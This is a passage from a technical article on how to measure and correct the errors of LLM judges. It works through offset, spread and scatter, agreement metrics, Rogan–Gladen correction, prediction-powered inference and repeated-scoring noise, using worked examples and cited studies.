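where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Adding 100 to every rating changes none of these probabilities. As Lyu and Thompson point out, the comparisons determine the ratings only up to location and scale. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) accordingly treats the win rate and the share of correct answers as two different quantities to estimate.

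### Three judges and five answers

In the following example, Judge A has an offset, Judge B has a spread mismatch and Judge C has scatter. Judge A, the generous judge, adds two points to every score. Judge B halves each score's distance from 5. Judge C scores two answers a point too high and two others a point too low.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
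| Humans | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Judge A | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Judge B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Judge C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Plotted against the human scores, A's and B's scores each lie on a rising straight line, so their Pearson correlations are 1. C's scores differ from their average by −2, −2, 0, 0 and 4, and the human scores differ from theirs by −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. The products of these differences sum to 20, and their squares sum to 24 for C and 20 for the humans. C's correlation is therefore 20/√(24 × 20) = 0.913.

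Mean squared error ranks the judges in a different order. Judge A's is 4, as before. Judge B's errors are 1.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.5, and their squares average 1. Judge C's errors are 1, −1, 0, −1 and 1, and their squares average 0.8.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.913 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.949 |
| AUROC (humans pass scores of 7 or more) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
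| Offset | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation (humans: 2) | 2 | 1 | 2.19 |
| Mean squared error | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Answers scoring 7 or more (humans: 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Correlation ranks the most accurate judge last. AUROC is the same for all three, because each gives its highest score to the one answer that humans pass. But with a pass mark of 7, judge A's scores give a pass rate of 60 percent, judge B's give zero, and only judge C's match the human rate of 20 percent.

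The three parts that Hebling Vieira uses explain the difference. Judge A's error is all squared offset, and judge B's is all spread mismatch. Judge C's error of 0.8 is made up of a covariance deficit of 0.764 and a spread mismatch of 0.036. Only the covariance deficit depends on correlation, so ranking the judges by correlation penalises C but not A or B.

Judge B also shows why checking the average isn't enough. Its mean score is exactly right, but it passes nobody because its scores stay too close to the middle to reach the pass mark.

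### Measures of absolute agreement

People who compare measuring instruments, such as two blood-pressure monitors, have long needed to know whether the readings are interchangeable. In *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, Vallejos (2026) plots one set of readings against the other to explain how correlation differs from agreement. Correlation measures how closely the points follow any straight line, while agreement measures how closely they follow the line where the two readings are equal.

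Mean squared error is the simplest such measure. Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, from 1989, puts agreement on a scale from −1 to 1:

ρ_c = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here s_xy is the covariance of the judge's scores and the human scores, and s_x and s_y are their standard deviations. The coefficient equals Pearson's r multiplied by a penalty factor:

C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²), where v = s_x/s_y and u = (x̄ − ȳ)/√(s_x s_y)

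The factor is 1 if the spreads and averages match, and smaller otherwise. Judge A has v = 1 and u = 1, so its concordance is 0.67. Judge B has v = 0.5 and u = 0, which gives a concordance of 0.80. Judge C's factor is 0.996, and its concordance is 0.91. The judges rank in the same order by mean squared error.

The two measures do not always agree. Pandit and Schuller derive the exact relation between them:

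ρ_c = 1 / (1 + MSE/(2s_xy))

The covariance in this formula makes concordance higher when a judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores. A judge that gave all five answers a 5 would have a mean squared error of 4, the same as judge A, but a concordance of 0. A judge that scored every answer 2.5 points above the human score would have a larger error, 6.25, but a concordance of 0.56. Someone who needs accurate scores would prefer the constant judge, even though it is useless for telling good answers from bad.

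Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and a residual. With n items and k raters, the coefficient for a single rater is

ICC(A,1) = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

where MS_I, MS_R and MS_E are the mean squares for items, raters and residuals in an analysis of variance. A lenient judge increases MS_R and so lowers the coefficient. For judge A and the humans, MS_I and MS_R are both 10 and MS_E is 0, which gives 10/(10 + 0.4 × 10) = 0.71. Judges B and C get 0.83 and 0.93. There is also a "consistency" form, which drops the rater term and gives judge A a perfect 1, so a report of an intraclass correlation means little unless it names the form.

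Bland and Altman's limits of agreement, which they introduced in the 1980s, have the advantage of being in scale points:

limits = mean difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences)

If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95 percent of them should fall within the limits. For judge A both limits are +2, because every difference is the same. For B they are −2.2 and +2.2, and for C they are −2.0 and +2.0. Five answers are far too few for a real estimate. The limits for B and C are similar, but a plot of each difference against the average of the two scores shows how the judges differ. B's points fall steadily from left to right because it overrates weak answers and underrates strong ones, while C's show no such pattern. B also breaks the assumption, which the systematic review *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* explains, that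 the mean and standard deviation of the differences are constant over the whole range.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* shows what the plot adds to a correlation. In one dataset with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, the plot shows a small systematic difference between two raters and much larger random differences. In an altered version of the data, one rater scores higher than the other at the low end and lower at the high end. The plot shows this disagreement, even though the Spearman correlation is 0.94.

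No single number identifies the cause of a disagreement. The software package *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), developed at Meta for checking substitute measurements, therefore runs separate tests for offset, noise, agreement, calibration, ranking and the overall distribution of scores. The table below lists which parts of a judge's error affect each metric.

| Metric | Offset | Spread mismatch | Scatter | What leaves the metric the same |
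|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | No | No | Yes | Any shift or positive rescaling of the judge's scores |
| Spearman, Kendall | No | No | Only if it changes the order or creates ties | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| AUROC | No | No | Only if it changes the order of a pass-fail pair or ties it | Any strictly increasing transformation; a new base rate |
| Win rate | No, if both systems get the same offset | No, if both get the same rescaling | Only if it changes a verdict | Any change in margins that changes no verdict |
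| Mean error | Yes, with its sign | No | No | Errors that cancel out |
| Mean squared error, Brier score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exchanging one kind of error for an equal amount of another |
| Lin's concordance, absolute-agreement ICC | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same shift or positive rescaling of judge and human scores |
| Bland–Altman limits and plot | Yes, as the centre | Yes, as a slope in the plot | Yes, as width | The same shift of judge and human scores |

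### What correlation tells us about scatter

Correlation does reflect some of a judge's errors, because scatter lowers it. The line that best predicts judge C's scores from the human scores has a slope of exactly 1, and the scatter around it accounts for C's entire mean squared error of 0.8. Without that scatter, C's correlation would have been 1.

But correlation determines only the scatter's share of the judge's variance, not its size in scale points, and that share also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. For a judge whose line has a slope of 1,

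r² = s_y² / (s_y² + scatter)

If a judge's scatter stays at 0.8, its correlation with human scores is 0.75 when those scores have a standard deviation of 1, 0.91 when it is 2, and 0.98 when it is 4. *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring*, an engineering study, repeats Bland and Altman's warning that a high correlation between two instruments may show only that the samples varied widely. An LLM judge that correlates highly with human scores on a mixture of excellent and hopeless answers may be much worse at separating the answers of two good systems.

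Correlation from a single run also does not separate two kinds of scatter, and Judge C's 0.913 is compatible with either. The judge might return the same five scores every time, because it consistently gives credit for something that the human graders do not. Or its errors might be random and differ on the next run. If they are random, averaging four runs would cut the scatter from 0.8 to 0.2 and raise the expected correlation to about 0.98. Averaging would change neither figure if the scores were the same every time.

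### The case for correlation

Many users of LLM judges only want to know which system or answer is better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that most applications don't even need a full ranking, because users only want to keep a few of the best responses or promote the strongest models. For these purposes judge A is as good as the humans, because its two extra points cancel when we subtract one system's average from another's. Judge B would halve the differences between systems but preserve their order.

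There is also an argument against requiring a judge to match the human scale. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares Claude's ratings with those of 16 experts and argues for correlations over agreement indices, on the grounds that those indices treat raters as interchangeable and assume that they use the scale in the same way. That is a fair reason if the judge's scores are only compared with one another, but not if somebody applies a human pass mark to them or reports their average as a measure of quality.

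Perhaps the best argument for correlation is the one behind potential skill, that a straight-line correction can remove offset and spread mismatch. Subtracting 2 from each of judge A's scores makes them perfect, and so does doubling the distance of each of judge B's scores from 5. The best straight-line correction for judge C only reduces its mean squared error from 0.8 to 0.67. Correlation therefore ranks the three judges correctly by how good they could become. In its guide *Forecast verification*, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research similarly calls AUROC a measure of "potential usefulness".

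A user who only needs verdicts can move the pass mark without changing the scores. A pass mark of 9 for judge A, or 6 for judge B, passes the same single answer as the human pass mark of 7. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove more generally that, after any non-decreasing recalibration, the verdicts given by a threshold on the new scores can also be obtained with a threshold on the original scores.

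Both repairs need human labels, though not necessarily many. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of one point, 100 labelled answers give an estimate of the offset with a standard error of 0.1 points. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a linear correction on a judge that scored 0.71 points too high on a scale from 1 to 5. With 100 labelled examples, the corrected average was within 0.08 points of the reference average. Pearson's correlation stayed at 0.896 whether the correction used 100 examples or 1,500, because a linear correction with a positive slope doesn't change it. The test was easy because Morandi had constructed the judge's errors artificially and used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones.

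Correcting a judge's scores can do harm when there are very few human labels. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-scored items, and Darmon and colleagues prove that one popular correction increases the error of a measurement that was already adequate. The labelled answers must also resemble the ones the judge will score later, and neither the judge nor the human standard may change in the meantime. Rescaling cannot fix scores that are unrelated to the human ones. A low correlation is therefore a good reason to reject a judge, even if a high one is a poor reason to accept it.

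### The condition: the same offset for every system

A constant offset cancels in a comparison only if it is the same for all the systems compared. For two systems,

difference in judge averages = difference in human averages + (offset for system 1 − offset for system 2)

Suppose humans rate system 2 an average of 0.3 points higher than system 1, and the judge matches every human score except that it adds half a point to each of system 1's answers. The judge then puts system 1 ahead by 0.2 points. If each system's human scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the sample contains equal numbers of answers from both, the correlation between judge and human scores is still 0.99. Scoring more answers would not correct the ranking, because the judge adds the half point to every answer from system 1.

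*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) states the condition for pairwise verdicts by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B)

The term γ is the advantage of appearing in a particular position, and λ_A and λ_B are the judge's affinities for the two systems. Only the difference between the affinities matters, so equal affinities cancel, however large they are.

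A common offset is sufficient if the judge's scores otherwise follow the human scores along a straight line. A perfect rank correlation does not guarantee a straight line. For example, suppose humans give one system's two answers 5 and 5 and another's 1 and 8, and the judge again returns the squares of the human scores. The first system has the higher human average, 5 against 4.5, but the judge's averages are 25 and 32.5. The judge therefore ranks the second system higher, even though it never scores a worse answer above a better one.

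There is reason to doubt that real judges meet the condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that comparing models is more fragile than evaluating one, because a correction that suits one model's answers may not suit another's. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites an analysis in which most judges favoured their own answers and those of closely related models. Darmon and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in product experiments, where a substitute measurement can be accurate on average and still give the wrong answer about a product change if its errors are related to who received the change.

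Evaluators can test the condition by having people score some answers from each system and comparing the offsets. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) did this with three human raters. Its judge scored answers produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the humans did, and answers produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The study concluded that the difference of 0.18 had no bearing on its results, partly because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). That doesn't establish that the offsets are equal. The true difference could still be 0.18 points or more, which would matter in any comparison between systems that are about that far apart. A precise test needs many labelled answers. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of one point, 100 labelled answers from each system give the difference in offsets a standard error of 0.14,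 and about 250 from each reduce it to 0.09.

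## Simulations: what judge errors do to pass rates and comparisons

A pass/fail judge can make two kinds of mistake: it can fail a good answer or pass a bad one. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, where a good answer is one that people would pass. If θ is the true pass rate and p is the judge's pass rate, then on average

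p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Suppose this judge grades 1,000 answers from each of two systems. The first has a true pass rate of 50 percent. The judge passes 450 of its 500 good answers and 150 of its 500 bad ones, for a measured pass rate of 60 percent. The second has a true pass rate of 90 percent. The judge passes 810 of its 900 good answers and 30 of its 100 bad ones, for a measured pass rate of 84 percent. The true gap between the systems is 40 points, but the measured gap is 24.

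| True pass rate | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| Offset (points) | +30 | +20 | +10 | 0 | −6 | −10 |

The offset changes sign at a true rate of 75 percent, where the bad answers that the judge passes (0.25 × 0.3) balance the good ones that it fails (0.75 × 0.1). In general, the offset is zero at a true rate of (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity). A developer who validated this judge on a set with 75 percent good answers would find no offset, and might then trust the judge's pass rate for a much weaker system.

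Grading more answers doesn't correct for the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge at 21 true pass rates, with 1,000 graded answers each time and 10,000 repetitions. At all but a few of these rates, the usual 95 percent confidence interval around the judge's pass rate almost never contained the true rate.

### Youden's J

The formula for p is a straight line in θ:

p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

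The slope, J, is Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. When we subtract one system's pass rate from another's, the constant cancels, and the judge's difference is J times the true difference. In the example, J is 0.6, so a true difference of 40 points becomes 24. A J of 1 preserves differences, a J of 0 removes them, and a negative J reverses their sign. A judge that accepts everything has a J of 0. If we code a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, J is also f̄₁ − f̄₀ in Yates's decomposition.

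Judges with the same J can have different offsets. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 also has a J of 0.6, but it gives the two systems pass rates of 40 and 64 percent instead of 60 and 84. Both rates are 20 points lower, and the gap between them is still 24 points.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that people who compare systems by pass rates or violation rates should choose the judge with the highest J. They recommend reporting it as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges in the same order. For a pass/fail judge, balanced accuracy is also the AUROC, so it doesn't measure the offset either.

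They tested the advice in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose true violation rates ranged from 1 to 50 percent. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly. They then used each of four metrics, computed on a separate labelled set, to choose a judge. One of these metrics, F1, combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged responses that are violations). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels.

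| Metric used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

(The main text gives the sample sizes as 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, and the appendix gives 2,000 for both.)

The ordering is plausible, but the scenarios favour balanced accuracy. The only task was to rank models, so a judge's offset could not make the ranking worse, and each judge had the same error rates for every model. Collot and colleagues also drew the judges' sensitivities and false alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, which makes half of the judges worse than chance. Real candidate judges probably differ less, which makes it harder to choose between them.

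The simulation did not include correlation or kappa, which Collot and colleagues reject on other grounds. They argue that these metrics measure consistency between two raters, when the aim is accuracy against the truth. That argument is weaker if the "truth" consists of noisy human labels. They also point out that agreement metrics depend on how common each label is. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.16 and Pearson's correlation from 0.61 to 0.28 when the share of good answers drops from 50 to 5 percent. Two developers could therefore test the same judge on different sets of answers and reach opposite conclusions about it.

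Dependence on the base rate is not always a fault, though. One of their own examples has 1,000 responses, of which 200 are violations. A sensitive judge catches 50 of the violations and wrongly flags 20 other responses, while a cautious judge catches 40 and wrongly flags none. The sensitive judge has the higher J, 0.225 against 0.200, so Collot and colleagues call it better. But its false alarms add random variation to every violation rate. To detect a small difference between two systems that both have violation rates near 20 percent, it would need about a third more responses than the cautious judge. Pearson's correlation gets this right, at 0.35 for the sensitive judge and 0.41 for the cautious one, because

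r = J × √[θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))]

and p(1 − p) is the variance of the judge's verdicts. With unlimited responses, any judge with a positive J and stable error rates would rank the systems correctly.

### Running the formula backwards

Anyone who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work back from its pass rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the calculation in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges:

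1. People label a sample of answers as good or bad, and the judge grades the same sample.
2. The share of good answers that the judge passes is its estimated sensitivity, and the share of bad answers that it fails is its estimated specificity.
3. The judge grades a much larger set of answers that nobody has labelled, which gives p.
4. The estimate of the true pass rate is (p + specificity − 1)/J.

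In the example, (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.50. Dividing by J undoes the shrinking, but it also magnifies every chance error in the numerator. If n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the labelled sample, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

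At a J of 0.2, the variance is 25 times the bracketed sum. More judge verdicts shrink only the first term, so the number of human labels soon limits the precision. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling ten good and ten bad answers, then using the judge's error rates on them to decide how to divide the remaining labels between good and bad answers.

The same method works for a scale with a few levels, but it requires estimating how often the judge gives each score to answers at each true level. In another simulation by Lee and colleagues, a judge that avoided extreme scores sorted 1,000 conference papers into six categories. It put 312 papers in "weak accept" instead of 250, and 40 in "strong reject" instead of 50. With 200 labelled papers, the correction brought these counts to 265 and 54. More levels mean more error rates to estimate, so rare categories need extra labels or have to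 be merged.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more direct route. They estimate the offset on a labelled sample and subtract it:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled answers − (judge's average − human average on labelled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 60 percent of the unlabelled answers. On the labelled sample it passes 61 percent and people pass 52 percent, so its offset is 9 points. Subtracting that from 60 gives an estimated pass rate of 51 percent for the unlabelled answers. The method also works for scores, and it doesn't require estimating sensitivity or specificity.

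If the judge has graded a very large number of answers, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the judge's errors divided by the number of human labels. With human labels alone, it is the variance of the human scores divided by the same number. The judge therefore helps if its errors vary less than the human scores do. In the earlier example with five answers, judge A's errors are all two points, so a single human label would correct its average. Judge B, whose scores stay too close to the middle, has an error variance of 1 against a human variance of 4, so an evaluation using it would need a quarter as many human labels as a purely human one. With the scattered judge C, it would need a fifth. If the judge's scores are as widely spread as the human ones, its correlation with them must exceed 0.5 to save any labels.

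A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. With the best λ and plenty of unlabelled answers, the evaluation needs 1 − r² times as many human labels as one without a judge. A judge with a correlation of 0.9 would save 81 percent of the labels, and one with a correlation of 0.5 would save 25 percent. The share of labels saved, r², equals potential skill, which is another reason to report Pearson's correlation.

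### When human labels alone are better

Suppose we have 200 human labels and 1,000 further verdicts from the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the true pass rate is 50 percent. The variance formulas give these results:

| Method | Estimate on average | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | ±10.3 points |
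| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 50% | ±5.7 points |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin of error, but it is the only estimate that is wrong on average. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than a simple average of the 200 labels, which doesn't use the judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan–Gladen does better than human labels, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge and a large labelled sample. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, and at that level the method does better only when the true pass rate is near 50 percent. At 0.9, it does better for true rates between about 17 and 83 percent. They checked seven judges against votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers. None met the condition, although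 stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, so whether a judge meets the condition also depends on the task.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen in large samples, if the labelled answers are a random sample of those being evaluated. In their simulations of a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge Claude Opus 4 against three other models on Chatbot Arena prompts, with a tenth of the human votes as labels. The 90 percent intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the original prediction-powered inference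 and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, intervals around the uncorrected win rate never contained the win rate from human votes.

Chen and colleagues did not compare these widths with those from human votes alone. Each labelled sample had only 41 to 49 votes, but averaging that many gives a 90 percent interval at most 26 points wide by the standard formula. The judges therefore seem to have added no precision. Their J values, estimated from one labelled sample, ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so even the best λ could not have greatly reduced the number of human votes needed.

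The PPI++ paper's claim that its intervals always improve on those from labelled data alone holds only as the number of labels grows large, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch*. With few labels, the error in estimating λ can outweigh the benefit of using the judge. For normally distributed scores, the judge helps only if its correlation with the labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is now the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to set λ and to estimate the average tends to make the intervals too narrow. Setting λ on one half of the labels and estimating the average on the other, then swapping the halves, avoids this but raises the required correlation for 20 labels to 0.35.

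The methods also need different labelled samples. Rogan–Gladen needs enough good answers and enough bad ones, but the sample's pass rate can differ from that of the answers under evaluation, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference needs a sample with the same average offset as the answers under evaluation, and a pass/fail judge's offset changes with the true pass rate.

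Suppose the labelled set has a true pass rate of 25 percent. The judge in the example passes 45 percent of it, so the estimated offset is 20 points. Subtracting 20 from the judge's 60 percent on the new answers gives 40 percent, but the true rate is 50, which is what Rogan–Gladen gives. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the labelled set's pass rate varied from 25 to 75 percent. Rogan–Gladen is therefore safer when the labelled set is old, and PPI++ is the better choice when it is a fresh random sample. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also uses a judge's estimated error rates, in a hypothesis test that limits the risk of a false positive.

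### Correcting some verdicts more than others

Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference correct an average, not individual verdicts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes CaLLM, a method that corrects individual verdicts from judges that compare two answers. The judge gives its confidence that people will prefer the answer shown first. That confidence may be right overall but too high when, say, the first answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. CaLLM is designed to make the average confidence match how often people prefer the first answer within many such groups at once, a goal known as multicalibration.

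It first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A learning algorithm takes a compressed version of this difference and the judge's confidence as input. It searches for kinds of comparison where the confidence is systematically too high or too low, without needing a list of them in advance, and corrects the confidence in those cases.

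The study tested CaLLM on five datasets of human preferences, with Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. It measured the largest accumulated gap between confidence and human choices in any group. CaLLM reduced this gap by a median of 64 percent for groups defined by position, 60 percent for length and 46 percent for model family, compared with 36, 22 and 31 percent for the best competing method in each case. When the algorithm also received the group labels, the errors fell further.

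The share of comparisons in which the judge agreed with people rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Unlike a correction that applies one increasing function to every score, CaLLM can shift the judge's confidence in opposite directions for two comparisons that started with equal confidence.

The method needs far more labels than correcting an average does. Each test trained it on four-fifths of a dataset, about 570 comparisons for the smallest and 59,000 for the largest. It worked best on the large datasets. On the smallest, a position error of about 13 percent remained. Rare groups are also hard to correct because they supply few labels.

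CaLLM fits the judge to human choices, so it should keep the judge's preference for long answers to the extent that people share it. Removing that preference can make the judge worse. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, longer summaries tended to get higher human scores (correlation 0.79), and correcting the judge for length lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

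### One correction for two models

A developer who compares a new model with an old one may already have human labels for the old model's answers. Rogan–Gladen makes it tempting to reuse them. If both models share one estimate of sensitivity and specificity, the specificity terms cancel and

estimated difference = (difference in the judge's pass rates) / J

This is the pass/fail version of assuming that the judge has the same offset for every system. It requires the judge's error rates to be the same for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key replaced human labels. The paper used a third of the questions to estimate the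 judges' error rates and the rest to compare the models.

In biology, the judge Gemma 4 31B passed 97.5 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6 percent of Gemma 3's. It was also worse at spotting Gemma 3's wrong answers. Its J was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma 3, although Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
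| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Judge's pass rates, uncorrected | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

The uncorrected comparison already ranked the wrong model higher. The shared correction divided that error by Qwen's J of 0.53, nearly doubling it, and the interval excluded the true difference by more than 16 points. Using separate error rates made the interval too wide to be useful, because Gemma 3's J was so close to zero. Only PPI++ ranked the right model higher. With the same total number of labels as the shared correction, its estimate was almost three times the true difference. With twice as many, its interval ran from 8.2 to 18.5 and still excluded the true difference.

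The study also derives the error that a shared correction introduces. If model 1 borrows model 2's error rates, its estimated accuracy is off in large samples by

[θ₁ × (sensitivity₁ − sensitivity₂) − (1 − θ₁) × (specificity₁ − specificity₂)] / J₂

With the biology figures, this comes to about −28 points, which accounts for most of the shared correction's 35-point underestimate of Gemma 3's accuracy.

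Some of the judge's apparent errors may have been sound judgments. A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a judge that fails such an answer disagrees with the reference label while doing what its prompt asked. If Gemma 3 reached right answers by bad reasoning more often than Qwen, that would explain part of the difference in J. The shared correction would still fail, because it requires the judge to disagree with the reference labels equally often for both models, whatever the reason for the disagreements.

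Simulations in the same study show that the problem does not depend on this prompt. In these simulations, one model's true accuracy was 5 points higher than the other's, and the judge's J for the weaker model was 0.3. When J for the better model reached 0.6, the difference calculated with the shared correction was further from the truth on average than the uncorrected difference.

Testing whether J differs between the models can reveal a bad case like biology, but it may miss a smaller problem. In mathematics, the same judge's J was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval from −10.6 to −1.0.

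An accurate comparison also doesn't show that a judge is good. On law questions, a different judge, Mistral Large, gave the two models pass rates of 72 and 70 percent, when their true accuracies were 33 and 31 percent. Its difference of 2.5 points almost matched the true 2.6, even though both pass rates were 39 points too high. The match was luck, because a judge with a J of 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other would be expected to shrink a 2.6-point gap to about half a point. Small differences in its error rates between the two models happened to make up the rest.

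## Repeated-scoring experiments: where a judge's variance comes from

A correlation from a single run does not show whether a judge's errors are random or would recur on the next run. Scoring the same answers again can separate the two.

In the simplest experiment, one judge scores every answer many times with the same prompt. In a crossed design, several judges each score every answer, ideally more than once. Researchers can also have an AI system answer each question several times, which shows how much the system's score depends on which answer it happened to generate.

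### Occasion, pattern and level noise

In this small example, two judges score three answers twice:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge P, run 1 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Judge P, run 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Judge Q, run 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Judge Q, run 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The twelve scores average 6 and have a variance of 5. The three answers average 4, 6 and 8, which accounts for 2.67 of the variance. Judge P's average is two points higher than judge Q's, which accounts for another 1.00.

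If the judges differed only in severity, P would average 5, 7 and 9 on the three answers, and Q would average 3, 5 and 7. P actually averages 6, 6 and 9, and Q averages 2, 6 and 7. P is therefore a point more generous to answer 1 than its general leniency explains, and a point less generous to answer 2, while Q does the reverse. These departures account for 0.67. The remaining 0.67 comes from differences between two runs of the same judge. (With real data, analysts also subtract the differences that chance would produce, because an average over a few runs still contains some run-to-run noise.)

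Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised this division in their 2021 book *Noise*, which is about human judgments such as prison sentences. Level noise is the difference in average severity between judges. Pattern noise arises when judges differ about particular cases, as when a generally lenient judge is hard on repeat offenders. Occasion noise arises when one person judges the same case differently at different times, which can happen because of mood or time of day. The book counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise and calls the rest "stable pattern noise".

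Suppose humans give the three answers 4, 6 and 8. Judge P's first run then correlates at only 0.50 with the human scores. Averaging P's two runs removes the occasion noise and raises the correlation to 0.87. Averaging P with Q raises it to 1, because their patterns happen to be exact opposites. Level noise doesn't affect either judge's own correlation, but if P scores some of the answers and Q scores the others, the gap in severity looks like a difference in quality. A reader who sees only the 0.50 can't tell which kind of noise to reduce.

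### How much one judge varies

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 questions from ten categories such as coding, writing and ethics. Each question had two answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Each judge scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10 and compared each pair of answers 50 times. The temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was at its default of 1.

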